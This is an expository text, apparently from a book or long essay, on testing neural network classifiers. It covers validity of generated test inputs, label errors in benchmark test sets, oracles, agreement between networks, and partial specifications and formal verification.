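Validators of the kind described here cannot detect this problem, because they check only whether i belongs to V, and a clear 1 is a valid digit. Whether the network is right depends on S(i), which may no longer contain the seed's label.

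### Why a high density can mislead

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a generative model may give higher density to images from another dataset than to images like those it was trained on. This is a more basic problem with using density to test validity. Dola and colleagues cite the example of an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, which can give higher density to the house numbers in SVHN. Any threshold low enough to admit most CIFAR-10 images would then also admit most of the house numbers. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN for their experiments because models trained on these datasets do not have this problem, so their results do not show how well the method would work on other data.

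The density of one exact input is different from the probability of getting an input of that kind. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, whereas about 13% of attempts give exactly ten tails, because there are some 17 trillion ways to arrange them. A validator that scored sequences by their probability would give its best score to a sequence that almost never occurs. The same can happen with images because they have thousands of pixels, so a plain, smooth picture may have a very high density and still be nothing like the training images.

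### Better generators and realism scores

Later researchers have had better generative models. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders with generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. For each kind of model, the same search program altered latent codes until the network under test gave an apparently wrong answer. The five tasks were MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas).

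Because Riccio and Tonella had found weaknesses in automated validators, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people instead, two for each image. The following table gives the results for the diffusion model with the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | Apparent errors | Valid according to both people | Valid and still showing the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
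| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

People confirmed only four of 95 apparent errors for house numbers, compared with 63 of 73 for pizzas. The diffusion model did best on the more complicated pictures, but the older models did better on MNIST, where the autoencoder produced 36 valid digits that kept their label and the GAN produced 42. People therefore still need to check the tests, even with a more advanced generator.

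Pulling generated images towards the average can make more of them valid. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this with a GAN by replacing each latent code w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average code and ψ is between 0 and 1. A smaller ψ gives a more typical image. After the images were screened automatically for the classifier's confidence and the similarity between the original and the altered image, people judged 44% of the MNIST tests valid with no adjustment and 80% with ψ = 0.6. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 25 tests per setting. The images also became more alike as ψ fell. A density cut-off has the same problem, because a test made only of typical, easily recognised digits leaves out the unusual handwriting that networks tend to misread.

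Controlling a diffusion model more closely can make its tests more likely to keep their original class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each test, pushing the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer while keeping the picture close to its starting point. In a survey about ImageNet pictures, people found the original class preserved in 79% of these tests, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion method and 29% for a GAN. They also rated the pictures as more realistic. The survey had only 20 valid responses and agreement between raters was fair at best, but the differences are large.

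Replacing the people with a realism score would be much cheaper, but the evidence on whether such scores agree with people is mixed. The usual scores compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features that a trained network extracts from them. Weissl and colleagues tried nine settings of their generator and found that one such score, the Fréchet inception distance, ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.82.

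In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) got a less encouraging result with a related score, the kernel inception distance. Their program applies combinations of changes such as blur, brightness and zoom to test images, and they calculated a score for each combination. Some combinations produced recognisable images, while others with the same score did not. Near the limit of validity, some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than images with better ones. They conclude that choosing a threshold requires knowledge of the application.

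These findings are compatible because a score that compares whole sets may rank a generator's settings correctly on average and still fail to show whether a particular image contains a legible digit. Testers can reasonably use such scores to tune a generator, but deciding which images belong to V requires checking each image individually.

### What the choice does to the error rate

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 valid inputs from the input distribution, and the network is wrong on 30 of them, or 3%. If the tester runs a validator before the test, and it wrongly rejects 50 of the inputs, including 20 that the network gets wrong, then 10 errors remain in 950 inputs, or about 1.05%. With ε set to 0.02, the network now seems to meet the condition, although its error rate on all 1,000 valid inputs is above the bound.

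A density validator rejects valid inputs when the training data contain few like them, and a network is most likely to fail on such inputs. Rejecting them therefore usually makes the network look better than it is. Rejecting valid inputs would not distort the estimate if they were no harder than the others. For example, if the network had failed on the 50 rejected inputs at the ordinary rate of 3%, the measured error rate would have stayed at about 3%.

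The relation between the rates is simple. Let q be the share of valid inputs that the validator rejects. Then:

true error rate = (1 − q) × error rate on accepted inputs + q × error rate on rejected inputs

In the example this is 0.95 × 0.0105 + 0.05 × 0.4, which gives 0.03. A tester who never labels the rejected inputs does not know their error rate, which is 0.4 here. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the error rate on the whole sample could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Even a validator that rejects very little can matter when ε is small. The autoencoder of Dola and colleagues rejected 0.3% of the MNIST test images, or about 30. If LeNet-1 had misclassified all of these, removing them would have lowered its error rate on the test set from 1.34% to 1.04%.

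Accepting invalid inputs makes a network look worse. If a validator accepted 50 blank images and the tester counted them all as errors, the measured error rate would be 80 in 1,050, or 7.6%.

To correct wrong rejections, people can look at the rejected inputs, or a random sample of them, and label the valid ones. In the example, they would check 50 images. An operational design domain can also exclude inputs on which a network does badly, but these exclusions are written down in advance, so the designers of the rest of the system know which conditions they have to handle by other means.

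## What stands in for the specification when there is none?

Even when an image is known to be valid, a tester still needs to know what the network should return for it. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. A printed calendar can serve as the oracle for `next_date`. Dola and colleagues observe that a good oracle is hard to build for a network because, unlike an ordinary program, it lacks a well-defined specification. This is called the oracle problem, and how serious it is depends on why the specification is missing.

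### Three ways to lack a specification

Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody recorded it. A photograph taken from a car does not come with the distance to the vehicle in front, and a scan does not come with a biopsy result. S(i) is then a fact about the road or the patient, and the condition is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. Other measurements, such as a laser rangefinder reading or a biopsy, can often supply S(i) for a particular input.

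For other tasks, such as deciding whether a garment in a photograph counts as a sweatshirt, no instrument measures the right answer, and S is whatever competent people would say. The condition then has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which people to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes how hard this was for the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers. The team first asked its seven annotators to mark every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices on first viewing. This changed S, although the images stayed the same. In the new labels,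 a third of the images have more than one right answer and 3.8% have none. Those with none count as invalid inputs, because the repaired condition requires at least one acceptable output.

Some labels in the same dataset are matters of fact. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". A vote would have been little help because the two species look almost identical to non-experts.

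People may also disagree when no further fact could settle the matter, for example about which of two chatbot replies is better. Developers can then accept any answer that enough people give, require the network to reproduce the distribution of people's answers, or leave such inputs out of V. These choices set different conditions, and a network may meet one and fail another, so its correctness on such an input is undefined until someone chooses.

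### What wrong labels do to the measured error

When S is missing, whatever the reason, testers usually use labels instead. Let m be the measured error, the share of inputs on which the network's output differs from the label. On the same inputs, let w be the share of labels that are wrong and r the network's true error rate.

If the network is wrong on an input whose label is right, its output differs from the label and the test counts an error. Every true error therefore either shows up in the test or falls on an input with a wrong label, which gives r ≤ m + w. Every error that the test counts involves a wrong output or a wrong label, so m ≤ r + w. Together, these show that the measured error m and the true error rate r differ by at most the label error rate w.

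With a measured error of 2% and 3% wrong labels, the true error rate is at most 5%. Subtracting 3% from 2% gives a negative number, which might suggest that the true rate could be zero. But a network that was always right would differ from every wrong label, and its measured error would be 3%. Each wrong label either shows up in the test or matches a wrong answer from the network, so w ≤ m + r, and the true rate here is at least 1%. Altogether:

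|m − w| ≤ r ≤ m + w

Both ends of this range are possible, as these counts for 1,000 images show.

| | Lowest true error rate | Highest true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong, label right | 0 | 20 |
| Network right, label wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 30 |
| Errors that the test counts | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong labels | 30 | 30 |
| True errors of the network | 10 | 50 |

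A developer who has set ε to 0.03 cannot tell from these figures whether the network meets the condition, and a better score would not help. A network that matched every label would repeat every wrong one, so its true error rate would be exactly 3%. Since m + w is never less than w, a developer cannot use this argument alone to show that the error rate is below 3% when 3% of the labels are wrong.

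If an input has several right answers, a network can differ from a right label and still be right. The true error rate may then be further below the measured one, but it is still at most m + w.

### Mistakes that networks learn from labels

The right-hand column shows the dangerous case, where the network repeats every wrong label and the test counts none of these errors. This case is also realistic, because the labels for training and testing usually come from the same process. A network cannot learn to predict a labeller's random slips, since they don't depend on the image. But if labellers regularly mistake one kind of snake for another, the network can learn to do the same, and its test score will improve. If the network's mistakes were independent of the labellers', the measured error could not be below 3%. A measured error of 2% therefore shows that the network repeats at least a third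 of the wrong labels.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning, which flags an example when a trained network gives its label a surprisingly low probability. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this measure. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches.

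Even the tiny figure for MNIST matters when comparing the best methods. It amounts to 15 wrong labels among 10,000, while the best current methods make about 13 errors by the original labels. If those 15 are the only wrong labels, the predictions of a network with 13 measured errors must match at least two of them, and its true number of errors could be anything from 2 to 28.

Northcutt and colleagues also found signs that networks learn labellers' mistakes. They compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from the method, because a network from the ResNet family had flagged the images and proposed the corrections, which probably favoured other networks in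 that family. On the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

The newer labels from Volkov and colleagues allow a comparison that does not depend on ResNet. They divided the images with a single right answer by whether the original label was correct. When it was correct, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, was right 97% of the time, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 was right 81% of the time. When the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. Labelling mistakes learned in training would explain why the order reverses, whereas the greater difficulty of these images for every model would not. The annotators saw suggestions from other models while they worked, which may have biased the result slightly.

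Automatic searches for wrong labels also miss mistakes that labellers share. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned lawsuit documents whose labels derive from non-specialists' tags. Over about two years, seven annotators found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning, an automatic method, estimated an error rate of between 2% and 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The networks it used had learned the labellers' conventions, so they gave many of the wrong labels a high probability.

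### Recent audits of test sets

Audits since 2025 have covered many tests for language models and often found far more than 3% of answers to be faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from fifteen older tests. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 27 of 300 school arithmetic problems in a test called SVAMP because they were badly written, and corrected the answers to three more. In one problem, someone has 14 bags, the question is how many bags there are, and the official answer is 2.

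Researchers tended to blame the last few percent of errors on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues found that this was often true, but that bad labels also hid real failures. On the cleaned tests, most models still failed some simple questions. For example, given a description of someone stirring coffee with a pen, many could not correctly identify whether the pen or the coffee was full of ink.

As Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge, a search that starts from disagreements misses every question on which all the models give the same wrong answer as the official label. In the left-hand column of the table above, a tester who checked only the 20 disagreements would find 20 wrong labels, conclude that the network was perfect, and miss the 10 errors it shares with the labels. To find those errors, the tester would also have to check a random sample of the inputs on which the network and the label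 agree.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the pattern of disagreement among 114 models to look for wrong official answers to almost 21,000 questions. Stronger models ordinarily match the official answer more often than weaker ones, so the answer is suspect if stronger models match it less often. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which very strong models always match the official answer and another on which they never do. They then ranked the questions by how much better the second curve fitted. GPT-5.4, another language model, judged that about 95% of the top 200 questions had wrong official answers.

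The suspect questions also revealed a model that may have learned a test's mistakes. Reward models score chatbot replies for use in training. Most of those in the study agreed with the wrong answers about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 did so 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the tests or that its developers had tuned it to them. Either would raise its test scores without making it better at judging replies.

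Harder questions seem to have worse labels. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check it with help from models. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided, in some cases because the experts could not agree. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, so the original had understated the models' performance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible answers. Others had several defensible answers. The answer to one, on metal fatigue, depended on whether the solver assumed a million or ten million load cycles, both standard choices.

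Even the people who run a test can badly misjudge its label error rate. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which runs the test, once had a random sample reviewed again and reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may not have made the official answer wrong, but a tester who used w = 0.05 in the inequality above could have been far too confident.

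Where a factual answer exists, a careful check can settle most cases. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an auditing program on the benchmark's 1,047 test labels, and at least four copies flagged each of 279 labels (26.6%) as faulty. Common errors in the original labelling were taking the wrong figures from the notes and combining figures incorrectly. Some notes lacked a figure that the calculation needed, so the right answer was that no score could be given.

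An oracle can also be a program. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in software and judges each repair by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of those reviewed. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The company had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set, but the faulty tasks still make up at least 16% of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of its tests are too strict, and others are so lenient that incomplete repairs pass.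 These faults push the score in opposite directions, so adding a few points would not correct it.

### Scoring a network against a spread of answers

When people disagree, a single label discards information. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. Suppose 30 people vote "cat" for a blurred photograph, 15 vote "dog" and 5 vote "deer". A majority rule makes "cat" the only right answer, while a rule that accepts any answer with at least 20% of the votes also allows "dog". *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the most common vote as the truth, and by that standard 0.8% of CIFAR-10's official labels are wrong.

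A tester can instead compare the network's probabilities with the shares of the vote, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One way to measure the difference is to take half the sum of the absolute differences. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 1 differs from the vote by (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. S(i) can then contain every set of probabilities within some tolerance τ of the vote, and the condition works as it does for numerical outputs.

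This rewards different behaviour from scoring against one person's answer. A network that always answers "cat" for this photograph agrees with a randomly chosen voter 60% of the time. A network that draws its answers in proportion to the votes reproduces the spread exactly but agrees only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The tolerance must also allow for the size of the panel. With 50 voters, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and with ten voters about 15.

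VQA v2 is a test made up of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. Disputed answers are more common among the questions that vision-language models fail than in the test as a whole, and their share rises as more models fail. Many of these failures are therefore weak evidence about the models. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 VQA questions they checked, including one that asked whether a baby had socks on, which the picture did not show. Removing such questions makes the test cleaner, but users may still ask them, and the error rate on the remaining questions does not cover them.

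For preferences, even the label error rate depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) re-examined 450 suspicious labels in a dataset of people's choices between two chatbot replies. One language model judged 191 of them to be wrong, but all three models consulted in the study agreed on only 38 of those.

### Agreement between networks

Testers without labels can compare networks with each other. In differential testing, they give the same input to several programs written for the same task. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. DeepXplore, one of the test generators that Dola and colleagues examined, compares several networks trained on the same data and searches for inputs on which they disagree.

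When each input has one right answer, disagreement between two networks gives a lower limit on the larger of their error rates. If they disagree on a share d of the inputs, at most one of them is right on each input where they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least d, and at least one network has an error rate of d/2 or more. If they disagree on 12% of inputs, at least one is wrong on at least 6% and fails the condition for ε = 0.05, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they disagree on 8%, both might meet the condition. When inputs have several right answers, disagreement doesn't by itself show an error, since two different translations of a sentence can both be good.

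Agreement between two networks puts no upper limit on their error rates. Two networks that always give the same answer have the same error rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. To get an upper limit, a tester needs to know how often one of them is wrong. The inequality for labels then applies, with that network in place of the labeller.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. More accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation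 between two models' errors was about 0.65 when the influence of extreme values was reduced. Removing questions with suspicious official answers made little difference, so the models did share these mistakes.

Image classifiers can also all be wrong about the same input. Among the ImageNet test images for which the predictions of all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group differ from the original label, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11% of all the images. Unanimous disagreement with a label is therefore a good reason to check it. But 204 of these images have a correct label and show a single labelled object, which all 66 classifiers misidentify.

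Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, nevertheless use agreement to predict which networks will generalise. They call their assumption the "Karenina hypothesis", after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families. There are many ways to be wrong, but right answers tend to be alike, so networks that agree are probably right. Their method has these steps:

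1. Train several networks on the same task, varying only the random choices made in training.
2. For each pair, find the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a chosen domain.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its largest differences from the others.
4. Remove the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

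The second step uses a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that none exists. If the outputs can differ by at most 8, the verifier first looks for an input on which they differ by at least 4. If there is none, it tries 2, and if it then finds one, it tries 3, halving the range each time. This search covers the whole domain, whereas testing on samples could miss the worst input.

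Suppose the largest difference between networks A and B is 0.2, between A and C 1.0, and between B and C 0.9. The scores are then 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.95 for C, so the method removes C. If A and B shared a mistake that C avoided, the method would remove the best of the three.

In one experiment, Amir and colleagues trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart. All of them did well on the short track used for training. For a track about four times as long, the method kept three networks. In simulations on the longer track, five of the 16 did well, including all three that the method had kept. Three networks picked at random would all have done well less than 2% of the time, so agreement clearly gave some indication of which networks were good.

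The method ranks networks but doesn't estimate their error rates. The score depends on the worst input, so a network that is wrong on one very rare input may score badly even though it easily meets the condition. The hypothesis also fits some tasks better than others. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, two good controllers may disagree as much as a good one and a bad one do. Amir and colleagues could confirm that they had kept good networks only because the simulator measured how well each one balanced the pole.

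### Can anyone check the condition if the specification is unavailable?

An inequality that contains S can be checked even when S is unavailable, because a test needs S(i) only for the inputs in the test. A clerk can read a handwritten 7 without being able to write down a rule that separates sevens from ones. Even the tester of `next_date` only looks up individual dates. So it is enough for someone to give the right answer for each test input, including any altered image whose original label may no longer be correct.

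This reply is convincing when S is a fact we can look up or measure for any input. It is weaker when the answer is available only for some inputs. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans look suspicious, so a test that uses biopsy results leaves out most of the scans that looked normal. It will not include tumours that both the network and the doctors miss. The test therefore measures the error rate for patients who had biopsies and gives little information about the rest.

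If S is defined as what competent people would say, their answers may be wrong. Estimating how often requires a better judge, whose answers may also be wrong. Developers can stop this regress by defining S as the result of a procedure, such as the majority verdict of five trained radiologists. The condition then has a clear meaning, and anyone with access to five such radiologists can check it. But it only requires agreement with the radiologists, so a network could satisfy it while missing every tumour they miss.

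When a question has no single answer, the objection holds until someone chooses a rule for which answers count as right. Expertise does not always help, as the 689 undecided questions in Humanity's Last Exam show.

Answering input by input also supports only claims based on samples. To prove that a network is right on every input in V, or to calculate its exact error rate, a program has to evaluate S on inputs that no person has seen, so someone must write down at least part of the specification.

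## How far do partial specifications go?

A partial specification is a written requirement that every correct network must satisfy, but that leaves many outputs open. For example, a driving network should never speed up towards a car just ahead. Outputs like this are easy to rule out, even though nobody can list every output that a correct driving network should give. If testers know that the requirement applies to an input, they do not need a label for that input, because a program can check the network's output against the requirement.

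### What a violation proves

Suppose the forms at the first office contain only the digits 1, 4 and 7, so a correct network never returns any other digit. The scanner network violates this requirement on the 1% of images where it reads the closed 4 as a 9, and anyone can tell that 9 is wrong without looking at the image. Its other mistake, reading the short-topped 7 as a 1, does not violate the requirement because 1 is an allowed digit. The violation rate is therefore 1%, while the error rate is 4%.

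Every violation is an error, so the violation rate is a lower limit on the error rate. If the violation rate exceeds ε, the network fails the condition. But a violation rate of zero puts no upper limit on the error rate. A network that returned 1 for every grid would never violate the requirement but would be wrong half the time.

Checking more requirements can raise the lower limit on the error rate. Testers have to count the inputs on which the network breaks at least one requirement, because adding the separate rates would count some inputs more than once. Many requirements apply only to certain inputs. If a requirement applies to 0.5% of inputs and the network breaks it on 20% of those, the network's overall error rate is at least 0.1%.

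All of this assumes that every correct network satisfies the requirement. If a correct network could violate it, a violation doesn't show that the network is incorrect. Several of the requirements below have this problem.

### Changes that should leave the answer alone

Some requirements relate two inputs to each other. In *metamorphic testing*, testers change an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then compare the network's outputs before and after. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes a car detector whose answer should stay the same when a car moves or changes size within the picture. It also describes a network that decides on loans. If two applicants differ only in income, the network should not approve the poorer one and refuse the richer one.

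Suppose a change should leave the answer alone and each input has one right answer. If the network's answer changes anyway, at least one of the two answers is wrong, just as when two networks disagree about an input. Let v be the share of inputs on which the answer changes, r the error rate on the original inputs and r′ the error rate on the changed ones. Then:

v ≤ r + r′

If the change preserves the input distribution, the network is wrong equally often on changed and original inputs, so r′ = r and the error rate is at least v/2. For example, an animal classifier might receive every photograph as often as its mirror image. If mirroring alters its answer on 6% of photographs, its error rate is at least 3%. The bound is half of v because a pair with different answers can count twice towards v, once starting from each image, while the network may be wrong on only one of the two.

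Few changes preserve the distribution exactly. Blurring every photograph, for instance, produces a set that is blurrier than the original. If blurring alters 6% of the answers, all the errors might be on blurred photographs that the network would never receive in use, so r could be zero. A weaker result holds if the change makes no kind of input more than k times as common. Then r′ is at most k × r, so r is at least v/(1 + k). With v = 6% and k = 3, the error rate is at least 1.5%.

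As with other partial specifications, passing the test puts no upper limit on how often a network is wrong. A classifier that calls every animal a cat would pass, because its answer stays the same however the input changes.

### Neighbourhoods of known inputs

Most research on verifying networks uses a requirement called robustness. A network is robust around a labelled image if it returns that image's label for every image in the neighbourhood, which is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. A neighbourhood contains far too many images to test one by one, but for small networks a verifier can sometimes prove that the requirement holds for all of them.

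Such neighbourhoods are small compared with the differences between real images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. The largest pixel change used in a 2021 competition for verification tools was 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Even the two most similar images of any digit differed by clearly more than this in at least one pixel. The verified neighbourhoods of the training images therefore covered none of the test images.

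Larger neighbourhoods would cover more inputs, but the network may fail inside them. For one training image of a 1, the network classifies another image within 0.2 of it as an 8, so no verifier could prove robustness at that distance. The nearest test images are often more than 0.2 away.

A proof of robustness around every training image puts practically no upper limit on the error rate, because new inputs almost never fall in those neighbourhoods. A failed proof also gives little information about the error rate. The verifier may return an altered image that the network gets wrong, but one image, even if it is valid, does not show how often similar images will occur.

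### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues described regions by the states of the network's neurons instead of by pixels, to cover more of the test images. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. They passed all the training images of one digit through the network and noted which neurons were active for at least 99% of the images and which were inactive for at least 99%. These neurons and their states form the digit's activation pattern. An image follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.

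A verifier then proved that the network returns 1 for every possible image that follows the pattern for 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Coverage is lower for the other digits, and the ten patterns together cover 78% of the test set. Requiring a neuron to behave the same way for all the training images, instead of 99% of them, leaves fewer neurons in the pattern. The pattern for 1 then covers 1,124 of the test images, but it also admits images that the network misclassifies.

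Geng and colleagues overstate their result when they call the verified pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The proof connects some of the network's neurons to its output and does not involve the specification S. If the network had learned to treat some sevens as ones, those sevens might follow the pattern for 1, and the proof would still hold. The paper includes a test image that is labeled 7 but follows the pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues blame the label, and they may be right, but a person has to look at the image to decide.

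An activation pattern is not a partial specification in the sense used here either, because it refers to one network's neurons. Another network could classify every digit correctly without having any such pattern. Bounding the error rate would still require labels to find out how often images that follow the pattern for 1 really show a 1.

### A second network inside the requirement

Requirements usually have the form "if the input satisfies a precondition, the output must satisfy a postcondition." This form works well when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as a robot's distances to nearby obstacles. Preconditions on images are much harder to write. A car should brake when a stop sign appears ahead, but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

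Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network, called a specification network, to check whether the precondition holds. For example, the driving network must brake whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. The verifier turns both networks into one set of equations and inequalities, with a variable for every neuron, and searches for an image on which the specification network detects a stop sign but the driving network does not brake. If no such image exists, the driving network satisfies the requirement on every image.

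The experiments used very small networks for digits and German traffic signs, with the signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One requirement was that the main network must output a certain class whenever the specification network recognised that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. It found counterexamples for all the digit networks except in one case, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution made the traffic signs easier. A specification network that rarely recognised its sign would also make the requirement easy to prove, because the requirement would rarely apply.

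How useful the proof is depends on how often the second network is wrong. Suppose stop signs appear in 5% of images and the second network misses 2% of them, which is 0.1% of all images. If the verifier has proved the requirement, the driving network can fail to brake for a sign only on images where the second network missed it, so the rate of this error is at most 0.1%. The requirements discussed so far could not give such a limit, but someone has to measure the 2% on labelled pictures of stop signs. The method therefore requires labels for a simpler recognition task instead of labels for a complicated driving task.

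The second network's false alarms matter when the proof fails. Suppose the driving network breaks the requirement on 0.4% of images, and the second network reports a sign that isn't there on 0.3%. The driving network could have been right not to brake on up to 0.3% of images, so we can be certain only that it was wrong on at least 0.1%.

Xie and colleagues advise training the second network on different data and with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. If both networks overlook signs partly covered by leaves, the requirement does not apply to those images and the proof succeeds anyway. The upper limit remains correct only if the labelled images that testers use to measure the second network's misses include such signs in realistic numbers.

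### Requirements in words

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo, Dola and Dwyer, 2025) uses a generator instead of a recogniser. The generator produces images that satisfy a precondition written in ordinary words, and the method checks the network's outputs against the postcondition. Dola and Dwyer also wrote the 2021 paper that contains the probabilistic condition.

Mozumder and colleagues' main example is a rule for a driving network that receives pictures from a camera behind the windscreen. "If a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane", the network must not accelerate. The rule comes from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely, which the state's driving manual explains as keeping a gap of two to four seconds. They deliberately made the precondition narrower than the law and the postcondition more lenient, since the rule does not require braking. They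 reason that any network that breaks the rule also breaks the law.

The method works as follows:

1. The developers define a glossary of terms such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", and a program labels every training image with the terms that apply to it.
2. The program selects the training images that satisfy the precondition and uses them to adjust Flux, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, with the precondition as their caption. Only a small set of added parameters changes.
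3. The adjusted generator produces new images from the same caption.
4. The network under test processes these images, and a program checks each output. For the rule above, it checks that the acceleration is not positive.

The labelling method depends on the images. For driving scenes from a simulator, a program uses a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights to work out where each one is relative to the car with the camera. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For faces and animals, a model answers questions about each picture, such as whether the animal has feathers.

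Adjusting the generator took 52 to 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, and each requirement needed its own adjusted version. Without this step, Flux produced plausible road scenes that differed from the training images, with cars driving the wrong way or the camera at the wrong height.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets:

| Images | Requirements | Example | Share of tests passed |
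|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 must get the label 7 | under 90% for thick sevens, about 97% or more for the rest |
| Faces | 6 | A person with eyeglasses and a hat must get the label "eyeglasses" | under 90% for two to four requirements, depending on who labelled the training images |
| Simulated driving | 7 | At a red or yellow light, the car must slow down | at least 99.7% for four requirements, much lower for three |
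| Animals | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some bird | 93.7% to 99.5% |

The digit classifier was right on 99.49% of the ordinary test images but failed on more than a tenth of the generated thick sevens. Testers can therefore use requirements to target kinds of input that are too rare to affect an ordinary score much. But the failure rate on thick sevens is not an error rate over D. Mozumder and colleagues chose combinations that each occur in less than about 1% of the data, so failing on every image of one such kind would add at most about one percentage point to the network's error rate. The generated thick sevens may also be harder or easier to read than those people write.

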